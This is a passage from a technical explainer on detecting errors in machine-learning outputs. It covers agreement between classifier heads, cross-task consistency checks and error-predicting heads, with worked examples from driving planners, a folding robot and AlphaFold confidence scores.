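The last two rows show how shared failures affect a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the heads disagree. It would miss 4% of head 1's mistakes if the heads' errors were independent, but with the shared failures it misses about half.

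Platanios and colleagues tested the independence assumption on a system that sorts noun phrases into 15 categories, such as "river" or "beverage". The system had four classifiers for each category. One used the spelling of the phrase, and the other three used the adjectives, the verbs or the wider wording that appeared with it on web pages. Solving the equations for three of the classifiers gave error rates that were off by 2.82 percentage points on average. An error of this size matters because, in three of the five categories they plot, no classifier was wrong more than about 10% of the time. Some estimates also fell outside the possible range of 0 to 50%.

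The designers had tried hard to make these classifiers err independently, but the rate at which two failed together still differed from the rate expected under independence, on average by about eight times the expected rate. There is less reason to expect independent errors from heads that read the same features than from classifiers that read different evidence.

Platanios and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption. For N classifiers, they treated the error rate of every subset as an unknown, which gives 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement equations. Of the many solutions, they chose the one with the least dependent errors by minimising the squared gaps between each joint error rate and the product of the individual rates. With all four classifiers, the average miss fell to 0.49 points, and the method ranked the classifiers correctly in every category. In a second test, on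 brain scans of people reading a novel, the miss was 10.97 points with four classifiers and 4.36 with eight.

This method helps when some groups of classifiers fail together more than others, but it would not correct the example in the table. Error rates of 5.1%, 14.8% and 14.8% would produce those agreement rates if the errors were independent, so a search for the least dependent solution would return them. Adding heads that share the same failures would not help, because the search would still favour the solution in which those heads were right.

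Some violations of independence can be detected. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the approach to larger groups by using the fact that, for independent classifiers, the covariance between any two classifiers' outputs is a product of one number for each. In the notation above, writing m for 2a − 1, four independent heads should satisfy m₁₂ × m₃₄ = m₁₃ × m₂₄. If heads 1 and 2 share a fault that the others lack, m₁₂ is too large and the two sides differ. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) proposes a stricter check. Error rates in a finite sample are ratios of whole numbers, so an irrational square root proves that the errors in the sample were not exactly independent. However, chance alone will produce an irrational root in most samples, and the check doesn't measure how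 large the dependence is.

### How little heads on one backbone disagree

Engineers often train several heads for the same task on one backbone, because running the extra heads takes almost no additional computation. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared ten such heads with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. They measured how well disagreement among the heads or networks separated familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones, and also tested a single network's own uncertainty.

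| AUROC for similar but unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads on one backbone | 0.502 | 0.681 |
| Ten separate networks | 0.901 | 0.783 |
| One network | 0.872 | 0.777 |

On CIFAR-10, disagreement between the ten heads was no better than chance. On both data sets, a single network with no extra heads did much better.

The same ten heads did well on CIFAR-10 in another test. Hofman and colleagues discarded the most uncertain predictions first and measured the accuracy of the rest. Averaged over all discard rates, accuracy was 99.4% for the ten heads, 99.7% for separate networks and 99.3% for one network. This test used total uncertainty, which includes each head's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between heads. The heads' total uncertainty could therefore be useful even though comparing them added little. On ImageNet, the ten heads reached 90.2%, below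 the single network's 92.7%.

Giving each member a few parameters of its own does not necessarily stop the members from making the same errors. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) studied a design in which all members share one set of weights but rescale them separately in each layer. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 54.7%, similar to the 57.5% of separately trained networks. But the divergence between its members' predicted probabilities was only 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the separate networks, so its members were often wrong together. Zamyatin and colleagues used a fairly small network and a short training run, and they note that the design's inventors reported better results with larger networks.

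How the heads are trained also matters. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes experiments with many linear heads on the frozen features of CLIP, the image-and-caption model mentioned earlier. The aim was to estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled data set. The method comes from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which reports a regularity among separately trained neural networks. Where accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data along a straight line, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. The procedure has three steps:

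1. Measure how often each pair of heads agrees on familiar data and on the new data.
2. Convert the rates with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relation straighter, and fit a line.
3. Apply the line to each head's known accuracy on familiar data.

This procedure requires agreement between the heads to fall along with their accuracy, but it doesn't require independent errors, as the equations for three heads do. Agreement reliably fell with accuracy only when each head started from different random weights. The average relative error of the estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was then 14.6%, compared with 37.0% when the heads differed only in the order of their training data and 35.9% when each was trained on a different tenth of the data. In the latter two cases, the heads were less accurate on the new data than on familiar data but agreed almost as often.

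A likely reason is that training barely changes a head's weights for features that rarely vary in the training data. These weights stay close to their random starting values, which differ between heads, so the heads' predictions differ when those features vary in new data.

Even with well-chosen heads, the raw agreement rate is a poor estimate of accuracy. On satellite photographs from new places and times, its relative error was 141%, compared with 7% to 14% for two versions of the line method. The line method also has limits, since neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line on a set of medical images from different hospitals. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the accuracy and agreement lines don't match for several other kinds of model, such as random forests.

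### Comparing outputs of different kinds

Heads that perform different tasks may be less likely to make the same mistake, but their outputs are harder to compare. One solution is to relate the outputs with logical rules. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later paper from the same line of work as the agreement equations, uses such rules to estimate the accuracy of classifiers for different categories. For example, if nothing can be both a city and an animal, and one classifier labels a phrase as a city while another labels it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

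Images offer few rules this strict, so *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax et al., 2020) trains networks to convert one output into another. One network predicts surface normals, the directions surfaces face, straight from the image. Another predicts depth, and a third turns the depth map into surface normals. If all three work, the direct route and the route through depth should give the same normals. The same test applies to routes through other outputs, such as shading or object edges.

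They combine the differences into a score called consistency energy. For an output k, such as surface normals, it is

energyₖ = average over i of (dᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference between the direct prediction and the one that passes through output i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference over the data set. The subtraction matters because translation networks make mistakes too. If the route through depth usually differs by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a difference of 0.16 contributes 3 to the average. A less reliable route with a standard deviation of 0.06 would contribute only 1.

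On indoor photographs, the energy had a correlation of 0.67 with the prediction error, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation in that error. It also separated indoor photographs from street scenes and images from the video game *Doom* with an AUROC of 0.95. The second test was fairly easy because the unfamiliar images looked so different from the indoor photographs.

Zamir and colleagues obtained these results with a separate network for each task, not with heads on a shared backbone, and trained the networks to be consistent with one another. They reason that the routes will agree on familiar images, because they were trained to, but will fail in different ways on difficult ones. They also trained a network with a shared backbone and one head per task, without the consistency training, and its outputs were less consistent. *TriangleNet* (2022) cites several other studies with the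 same finding. Heads for different tasks on one backbone can therefore disagree a great deal, unlike heads for the same task. The 0.67 does not show whether that disagreement tracks the heads' errors as well as the energy did.

The choice of consistency measure can also change the conclusion. *Geometric Collapse* (2026) tests a depth network on street videos with the edges scrambled in part of each frame. It uses the predicted depths to project one frame onto another and compares the results outside the scrambled area. The depths matched less well than with clean images, but the colours matched better, so a monitor based on colour would have recorded an improvement.

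Translation and geometry both work better for some pairs of tasks than for others. A depth map nearly determines the surface normals, but the label "car" is compatible with almost any distance. Zamir and colleagues worked mainly with outputs that have a value for every pixel, and expect classification to be harder because so many different scenes share one label. Simpler rules also fail in some cases. For example, a monitor can require the borders in a label map to coincide with jumps in depth, but the border between a road and a level pavement has no such jump.

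### Learning which uncertainties to trust

The method of Sun and colleagues needs only an uncertainty map for each task, so the outputs don't have to be comparable. It learns how much weight to give each map in different parts of the image.

A small network receives the image and the predictions of all tasks, and produces a weight map Wᵢ for each task. The estimated error of the main output at each pixel is the weighted sum of the uncertainties Uᵢ:

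estimated error = W₁U₁ + W₂U₂ + … + WₙUₙ

Sun and colleagues trained the weights on 2,975 labelled street images by comparing this sum with the actual error. The monitor therefore needs labels for training but not at run time. The weights can vary by location, so uncertainty about depth might count for more at the edge of a vehicle than on an open road. The correlation with labelling errors was 0.649 with a separate weight for every pixel, but only 0.437 with one weight for each block of 128 × 128 pixels.

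In their results, the original uncertainty map for the pixel labels had a correlation of 0.450 with the errors, and training the weights with that map alone improved the correlation only a little. Adding depth raised it to 0.609, and adding surface normals accounted for the rest of the gain. A fourth task, which separates individual objects, lowered it slightly to 0.641. For errors in depth, adding the pixel labels raised the correlation only from 0.483 to 0.489, but adding surface normals as well raised it to 0.646. The most useful extra task therefore depends on which output the monitor checks.

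The gain was smaller when the starting point was better. The entropy of the label probabilities measures how evenly they are spread over the classes and needs no extra network. On clear images, the full method raised the correlation from 0.572 with entropy alone to 0.681. In simulated fog, the correlation rose only from 0.619 to 0.628. On night images it fell from 0.578 to 0.544, although average precision for finding errors rose from 0.830 to 0.867. An engineer who already has good label probabilities should expect less benefit than the increase from 0.450 to 0.649 suggests, especially in conditions that differ from the training data.

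### Choosing what to share and how to compare

Sharing a backbone helped Klingner and colleagues because their laser scanner gave them a known answer for one task, which let them detect failures that both tasks had in common. A monitor that only compares outputs has no known answer to check against, so shared features are a risk because it can miss these common failures.

Separate networks are the safer choice for comparison, but they multiply the compute required and can be less independent than they appear. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to reach similar solutions, and proposes adding a smaller second model, which takes less compute than a full ensemble. Another compromise is to share only the early part of the network. *Divergent Ensemble Networks* (2024) uses one shared input layer followed by independent branches, and reports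 uncertainty estimates at least as good as those of ordinary ensembles. Researchers have also tried to keep heads different by rewarding disagreement or by weighting the training examples differently for each head. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes such methods as an active area of research and notes that how much a shared backbone makes heads converge is still an open question.

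A check that uses a different sensor is more independent than one that uses a different network, because a camera fault cannot corrupt a laser scan. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a monitor that compares the geometry of predicted pixel labels with laser measurements. According to the survey, such checks are powerful but mostly limited to tasks that involve geometry. A simple sensor reading cannot adequately check the output of a purely semantic task, such as image classification.

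Heads for the same task can be compared directly, without translating their outputs, and so can repeated answers from one language model. The comparison can be hard or soft. Hard agreement means only that the final answers match. The equations for three heads require this kind of comparison and exactly two possible answers. With ten classes, two heads can both be wrong and still disagree, so an engineer would have to apply the equations to one class at a time, as "cat or not cat".

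Soft agreement compares the predicted probabilities. If one head gives "pedestrian" a probability of 95% and another gives it 55%, they agree under the hard measure even though their probabilities differ widely. A common soft measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. In this example, using natural logarithms, the total uncertainty is 0.56 (the entropy of the averaged prediction of 75%), and the heads' individual uncertainty averages 0.44, so the divergence is 0.12. Reporting the divergence separately from the individual uncertainty shows whether comparing the heads adds any information. If the divergence stays near zero on inputs the heads get wrong, the extra heads are not working as a check.

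Before relying on disagreement, a team can measure how often the heads share a wrong answer on a labelled sample that resembles the inputs expected in use. If all heads give the same wrong answer on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and the main output is wrong on 100, no threshold on hard disagreement can catch more than half of the main output's errors. A soft measure might catch some of the 50 shared errors, but only where the heads differ in their confidence.

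## Training a head to predict the main output's error

Comparing the heads' outputs cannot reveal an error when every head gives the same wrong answer. If engineers have labelled examples of such errors, they can train an error-predicting head to recognise the features that accompany them. The head needs many examples of the main output failing, which are hard to collect because a good model makes few errors.

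### The procedure

1. Run the main model on labelled inputs. For each input, store the backbone's features, the main output and the right answer.
2. Choose an error target, which is the number the head will learn to predict. It can be binary (right or wrong), the value of the main model's loss, or the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Divide the data. Ideally, the head trains on inputs that the main model did not train on. Related inputs, such as frames from one drive, stay in the same part, and separate parts are kept for calibration and for the final test.
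4. Train the head, either on a frozen backbone or together with the main model, and compensate for the rarity of errors.
5. Calibrate the head by comparing its scores with actual error rates and fitting a function that converts scores into risks.

### What the head should predict

A binary target matches the monitor's task, but it gives small and large errors the same label. The main model's loss is a more detailed target. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit the idea of predicting it to Yoo and Kweon (2019). An extra module takes the main model's intermediate features as input and learns to estimate the loss, usually by minimising the squared difference between the estimate and the actual loss.

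For classifiers, *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed a target called the true-class probability, which is the probability the classifier gave to the right class. The usual confidence score is the top probability, which belongs to whichever class the classifier chose.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Right class | Top probability | True-class probability |
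|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Cat | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Dog | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The classifier is right about A and B and wrong about C and D, which gives four pairs of an error and a correct output. The error has the lower top probability in only one pair (C with A), so the AUROC for top probability is 0.25. The error has the lower true-class probability in all four pairs, so the AUROC for true-class probability is 1.

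If the target, the true-class probability, is above 1/2, the classifier is right, because no other class can have as much. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the classifier is wrong, because some other class must have more than 1/K. Between these values, a wrong output can have a higher target than a correct one. For example, a classifier that assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 is right if the first class is the true one, and the target is 0.40. If it assigns 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 and the second class is the true one, it is wrong, but the target is 0.42.

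Dividing by the top probability removes the overlap. The target is then 1 for every correct output and 0.42/0.48 = 0.875 for the error in the last example. Corbière and colleagues warn that this ratio may be harder to learn, since the head must predict the same value for every correct output.

The head can only estimate these targets at run time, because each depends on the right answer. Perfect separation in the table therefore does not mean perfect detection. A binary target also separates errors from correct outputs perfectly, but the true-class probability gives the head more to learn from each example. A binary target is 0 for both C and D, whereas the true-class probability shows that D is much further from the right answer.

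Corbière and colleagues compared the targets on CIFAR-10 and on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel. The figures are average precision for finding errors.

| | Top probability, no head | Head with binary target | Head with true-class probability | Head with ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| CamVid | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

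The ratio did best on CamVid, where every pixel is an example and so there are many errors. Changing the target changed the results by two or three points, and AUROC improved by less than one point over the top probability on both data sets. The gain was much larger for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where average precision rose from 37.7% to 57.4%. Such gains are possible only if the features identify some group of inputs on which the classifier's confidence is too high or too low, though that confidence may be right on average.

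Teams without labelled errors sometimes train the head on a substitute target. In *FoMo-X*, Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026) trained a head on a model that finds outliers in tables of data. The head predicts how much the model's output varies over repeated runs when dropout switches off random units. It needs only a single run, which saves time, but it inherits any failure of this variation to reflect errors. The variation can be a poor indicator of errors in driving plans. When Xiong and colleagues used dropout to vary a planner's path, the variation detected collisions with an AUROC of only 0.64.

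### Why the training set has too few errors

A network makes few mistakes on its training data because it fits that data closely. On CIFAR-100, Corbière and colleagues' classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images and 66.0% of held-out ones. At these rates, if they hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, the classifier makes about 1,700 errors on those 5,000 and about 2,000 on the other 45,000.

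The network's errors on its training data also differ from the errors it makes in use. The training errors are on cases that it could not fit even when given the label, such as mislabelled images. Most errors in use are on images that it would have fitted easily if it had trained on them. A head trained only on the first kind of error therefore gets little training signal for recognising the second.

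But holding out data also has a drawback. Corbière and colleagues trained their head once on the classifier's training data and once on a held-out tenth of it. The table gives the average precision for finding errors in each case.

| Data set and network | Top probability, no head | Head trained on training data | Head trained on held-out tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
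| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid | 48.5% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

On MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was above 97% on both the training set and the held-out set, so the 6,000 held-out digits included fewer than 180 errors. A head trained on the held-out set predicted errors less well than the classifier's top probability did. On CIFAR-100, where the two sets contained similar numbers of errors, training the head on the held-out set worked slightly better than training it on the training set.

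The number of errors in the held-out set is therefore a better guide than the number of inputs to whether the set is large enough to train the head. A team with a few thousand held-out errors can train the head on the held-out set alone. A team with fewer than 200 needs more labelled data, or it can train the head on the main model's training set, although the errors there are unrepresentative. In either case, the final test needs inputs that neither the main model nor the head has seen.

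Testing the head on inputs closely related to its training data can overstate how well it predicts errors. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if an engineer splits frames at random between training and test sets, the head can do well by recognising scenes from training. Xiong and colleagues tested their monitor on 20 simulated scenarios built from 14 recorded scenes, one of which appeared in three scenarios. They kept all runs of a scene in the same fold. They also computed confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes, because thousands of frames from 14 scenes provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames.

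### Rare errors and calibration

When errors are rare, a head can reach a low loss by predicting "no error" every time. Xiong and colleagues, whose monitor predicts collisions, addressed this in two ways. They trained four heads, each on all the collisions and a different quarter of the other frames, and averaged the results. They also used the focal loss, which multiplies each example's usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the head assigns to the correct answer. This multiplies the loss by 0.01 when p = 0.9 and by 0.25 when p = 0.5, so training concentrates on the hard cases.

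Both remedies distort the head's risk estimates. Xiong and colleagues weighted the classes so that collisions and other frames have equal total weight within each of the four training sets. A head that had learned nothing would therefore output a risk of about 50%, although collisions occur in only about 8% of frames. The estimates can still rank the frames well, but they are not probabilities. Xiong and colleagues did not calibrate them and suggest doing so in future work.

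A predicted true-class probability also needs to be converted into an error risk, because it estimates how much probability the classifier gave the right class, not how often the classifier is right. The simplest conversion groups reserved inputs by score and counts the errors in each group. If the classifier is wrong on 120 of 400 inputs with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the monitor reports a 30% risk for that range, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. When there are too few errors to fill the groups, engineers can fit a smooth two-parameter curve instead. The reserved inputs must have the natural share of errors, or the conversion will repeat the distortion.

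### Frozen or joint training

Freezing the backbone leaves the main output unchanged. Klüttermann and colleagues point out that it also lets engineers add heads one at a time without retraining anything else. In joint training, the backbone can learn features that make errors easier to predict, but the main output may become less accurate. According to Xiong and colleagues, later work on loss prediction froze the main model to avoid this.

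Corbière and colleagues first trained the head on the frozen backbone, then fine-tuned it together with a copy of the backbone. The original backbone still produces the classifications, so they do not change. Fine-tuning raised average precision from 43.9% to 45.9% on MNIST and from 72.7% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100. However, every input must also pass through the copy, which is a lot of extra computation for a gain of one or two points.

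*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) gives an example of joint training in a controller for a clothes-folding robot. The controller won the simulated round of a robotics competition, with 79.6% of folds successful, and came second in the round with physical robots. One network predicts the robot's movements and, through a linear head, the probability that the current attempt will succeed. The head's loss has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for the movement loss, and its gradients flow into the backbone. During data collection, if the smoothed success probability falls more than 0.12 below an earlier peak that was above 0.25, the software saves the state of the simulation so that the robot can practise from there.

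Larchenko reports that the extra heads overfitted massively. Their success predictions became extreme and useless on attempts the network had already trained on. The solution was to record every prediction during the attempt, before the network had trained on it. In a system that keeps collecting new data, each attempt is held-out data until the network trains on it.

Larchenko also used these records to measure the head's calibration, by calculating the slope of the line that best predicts actual future reward from the head's estimate. The slope was between roughly 0.4 and 0.8, and often near 0.5, while a perfect predictor would have a slope of 1. At 0.5, a difference of 20 points between two estimates predicts a difference of only 10 in actual reward.

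The head was also biased towards predicting failure when an attempt was almost finished, a problem that affects any monitor trained on individual frames. A successful attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, while a near miss can stay almost finished for many frames. Suppose 100 attempts reach this stage, of which 80 succeed after 5 more frames and 20 stay stuck for 100 frames. Only 400 of the 2,400 frames come from successes, so a head that fits the frames perfectly predicts a 17% chance of success instead of 80%. Larchenko gave the last 20 frames of each success 20 times the normal weight, which would restore the estimate in this example to 80%.

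Another head estimated how much a planned set of movements would raise or lower the chance of success. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the outcome, but Larchenko found that choosing the highest-scoring of two or three candidate plans consistently beat using a single plan. He suspects that the choice matters only at the rare moments when the candidates really differ. The project included few controlled comparisons, so this explanation is untested, and it is unclear how much the heads contributed to the robot's success.

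### Predicting a driving planner's collisions

Xiong and colleagues built RiskMonitor for end-to-end planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. They keep the planner frozen. For each frame, the planner produces internal vectors, called tokens, one for its own plan and one for each nearby road user. One version of the monitor, RiskMonitor-T, uses only these tokens. The other, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the planner's explicit predictions, including the distance between the car and each road user at six moments over the next three seconds. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to its overall estimate, because hitting any one of them is a collision.

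The target comes from the collision loss, which planners of this type use in training. The loss is positive if the planned path brings the car within a metre of where another object actually went. Xiong and colleagues train the head to predict only whether the loss is positive. The size of the loss depends on overlap but not on speed, so it is a poor measure of how serious a crash would be.

The monitor was trained on 700 recorded scenes and tested on 150 others, with four planners. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans counted as collisions. The table shows the range over the four planners.

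| Monitor | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: do the predicted paths overlap? | 0.716–0.786 | 36.6–47.5% |
| Small network that reads only the plan's token | 0.770–0.811 | 20.2–36.7% |
| RiskMonitor-T (all tokens) | 0.824–0.876 | 36.0–46.1% |
| RiskMonitor-G (tokens and explicit predictions) | 0.903–0.908 | 51.0–61.8% |

The fixed rule is a strong baseline. Its alarms are mostly correct, but they cover only 45% to 61% of the collisions, and it scores all other frames zero. The monitor that uses only internal features has no better average precision than the rule. Most of the improvement came from adding the explicit predictions, which are available without access to the planner's internals. Xiong and colleagues did not test a trained monitor that uses only these predictions, so their results do not show how much the internal features contribute when the two are combined.

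The monitor also sometimes fails when the planner does. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. With the planner UniAD and a threshold that allows alarms on 10% of safe frames, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones. UniAD passes on information only about road users it is tracking. With two other planners, VAD and SparseDrive, the monitor caught collisions with undetected objects at least as often as those with detected ones. Xiong and colleagues also had to exclude 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames for UniAD because it was tracking no vehicle in them, which left the monitor with nothing to score.

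The results are less encouraging when counted by whole episodes instead of frames. RiskMonitor-G caught 34% to 54% of the collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. A practical system could tolerate perhaps one false alarm an hour, but 50 minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate that low.

Xiong and colleagues then connected the monitors to the brakes in a simulator, with UniAD as the planner. After the first alarm, the car braked to a stop and stayed there. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

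| Scenario | No monitor | Fixed rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The fixed rule does almost as well as RiskMonitor-G except against oncoming vehicles. RiskMonitor-T prevented more collisions on average than the rule, although its AUROC in the simulator was slightly lower (0.776 compared with 0.798). AUROC does not account for how early a warning comes, and early warning may matter most when the other vehicle approaches fast.

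Every scenario in this test is dangerous, so the test does not penalize unnecessary stops. The results show that the alarms often come early enough to be useful, but they do not show that the car could drive normally with them. A comparison with a car that brakes immediately in every run would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right moment to brake.

### AlphaFold's confidence heads

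The most widely used error-predicting heads are probably those of AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, with a confidence score for every amino acid (*Fold or flop*, 2026). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a large backbone that produces features for each amino acid and each pair of amino acids. The main output is the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

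A small network takes the final features of each amino acid and produces the pLDDT, a prediction of its score on the local distance difference test (LDDT). LDDT compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. For pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, it calculates the share of distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then averages the four shares. A prediction that reproduces 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the distances at the four tolerances scores 77.5 out of 100.

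A second head, a linear layer on the features of each pair of amino acids, outputs the predicted aligned error. The University of Virginia's *Confidence Metrics* page defines this as the expected error in the position of one amino acid when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another. AlphaFold combines these errors into the pTM, an estimate of a standard score for how well the whole predicted structure matches the true one.

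AlphaFold's pLDDT head is trained on structures that laboratories have measured. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains that the head receives 384 numbers for each amino acid and learns to predict the LDDT score of the network's own structure while the network is being trained. The head therefore learns from the main model's training data, which worked poorly for the folding robot's success head. A likely reason it works here is that the target is continuous. A predicted structure is almost never exact, so every amino acid provides a measurable error, and training does not depend on rare failures.

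Later structures, which were not in the training data, provide a fair test. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared predicted and actual scores for 2.76 million amino acids. The best-fitting line was

actual score = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

A pLDDT of 90 therefore corresponds to an average score of 88.9, and a pLDDT of 70 corresponds to 69.6. The head is well calibrated on average, but individual scores scatter widely around these averages. The correlation between pLDDT and the score was 0.73, so pLDDT explains about 53% of the variation. This correlation pools easy and difficult proteins, so it does not show how well the head finds the worst parts of a single protein. Averaged over whole protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 for pLDDT and 0.85 for pTM.

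Biologists mostly apply thresholds to pLDDT scores. Above 70, the predicted path of the protein's main chain is generally correct. Above 90, the side chains are usually well placed too, but about 20% point in the wrong direction at their first bond. About 58% of the amino acids in human proteins have a pLDDT above 70, and 36% are above 90.

A low pLDDT score can mean that AlphaFold has made a mistake or that this part of the protein is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low pLDDT identified disordered regions with an AUROC of 0.897. Another AlphaFold head, trained to predict whether an experiment would resolve an amino acid's position, reached 0.921 on the same task.

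High pLDDT can also be misleading, because it measures only local accuracy. Many proteins consist of several compact units, called domains, joined by flexible links. AlphaFold can predict each domain correctly, with high pLDDT throughout, and still place the domains wrongly relative to each other. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* therefore recommends using pLDDT to judge confidence within a single domain. The predicted aligned error is the appropriate check between domains. If the head detects the misplacement, the predicted error is small for two amino acids in the same domain and large for two in different domains.

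Even scores for whole structures can be much too high. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that pTM had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual score across 151 long proteins, but greatly overestimated it for some of them. They judged some of these AlphaFold structures to be real failures. Others, including the most extreme case, protein chain 6OFS, appeared to be plausible shapes of the same protein that differed from the one recorded in the experiment, so the measured error may overstate how wrong the predictions were.

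## Testing whether the head adds anything to the main output's own confidence

Most classifiers already report a confidence with every output, with no extra computation. An error-predicting head is worth adding only if it catches errors that this confidence misses. Corbière and colleagues' head improved AUROC only slightly on CIFAR-10 and CamVid, which gives some reason to doubt that such heads do.

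### When a head can beat the main output's confidence

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about predictors for yes-or-no questions. The predictor outputs a probability p that the answer is yes. The true answer y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the loss can be the squared error (y − p)².

Every such output implies an estimate of its own loss. If the answer really is yes with probability p, the expected squared error is

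p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

An output of 0.8 implies an expected loss of 0.16. A head that predicts the loss has an advantage if its estimates have a lower mean squared error than these implied estimates, and the size of the advantage is the difference between the two errors.

The theorem links this advantage to multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be calibrated within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Formally, one chooses a class of weight functions c, each of which gives every input a number between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value that any c in the class gives to

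| average of (y − p) × c |

If c is 1 for night images and 0 for all others, this expression measures how far the probabilities for night images are too high or too low on average. The theorem then states that

½ × (best advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The error's weight functions come from the heads under consideration, and the right-hand side also allows blends of a head with the implied estimate. A head can therefore beat the predictor's own estimate only if the predictor is miscalibrated on some subgroup that the head can identify. If such a subgroup exists, some head can use it to beat that estimate.

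The proof starts from the gap between the actual loss and the implied estimate:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

Suppose a head adds a correction δ to the implied estimate. Its advantage is then

2 × average of δ(1 − 2p)(y − p) − average of δ²

This is positive only if the first average is positive, and then δ(1 − 2p) is a weight function that reveals miscalibration. Conversely, if some δ between −1 and 1 makes the first average equal to β, adding βδ to the implied estimate gives an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β².

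### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a classifier reports an 80% probability of a pedestrian for 1,000 day images and 1,000 night images.

| | Day | Night | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported probability | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share with a pedestrian | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Implied squared error | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual average squared error | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The classifier is calibrated overall but not within each group. A head that recognises night images can predict 0.25 for them and 0.07 for the others, instead of 0.16 for both, which gives it an advantage of 0.09² = 0.0081. The head also helps to find errors. All 2,000 outputs have the same confidence, so confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. The head's AUROC is 0.73, because 350 of the 400 errors are at night.

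However, the classifier could use the same information. If engineers correct it to report 95% by day and 65% at night, its average squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. Its own confidence then has the same AUROC as the head, 0.73, so the head no longer has an advantage. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that after training a network with a prediction head and a loss head, either the loss head adds little or the prediction head could be better. A team that can still change the main model should therefore use a successful error-predicting head to identify what to correct.

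The theorem can't be used to detect miscalibration at p = 0.5, because the squared error there is 0.25 whatever the answer. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 may be badly miscalibrated, but no head can predict its loss better than the 0.25 implied by its output.

A better estimate of the loss also does not always help to find errors. Suppose pedestrians were present in only 60% of both the day and the night images. The actual average loss would be 0.28, so a head that always reported 0.28 would estimate it better than the 0.16 implied by the main output's confidence. But the head's AUROC would still be 0.5, because it would give every output the same score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same point about recalibration. An order-preserving function can make confidences match the error rates, but it cannot move a wrong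 output below a correct one in the ranking.

### What the head can see

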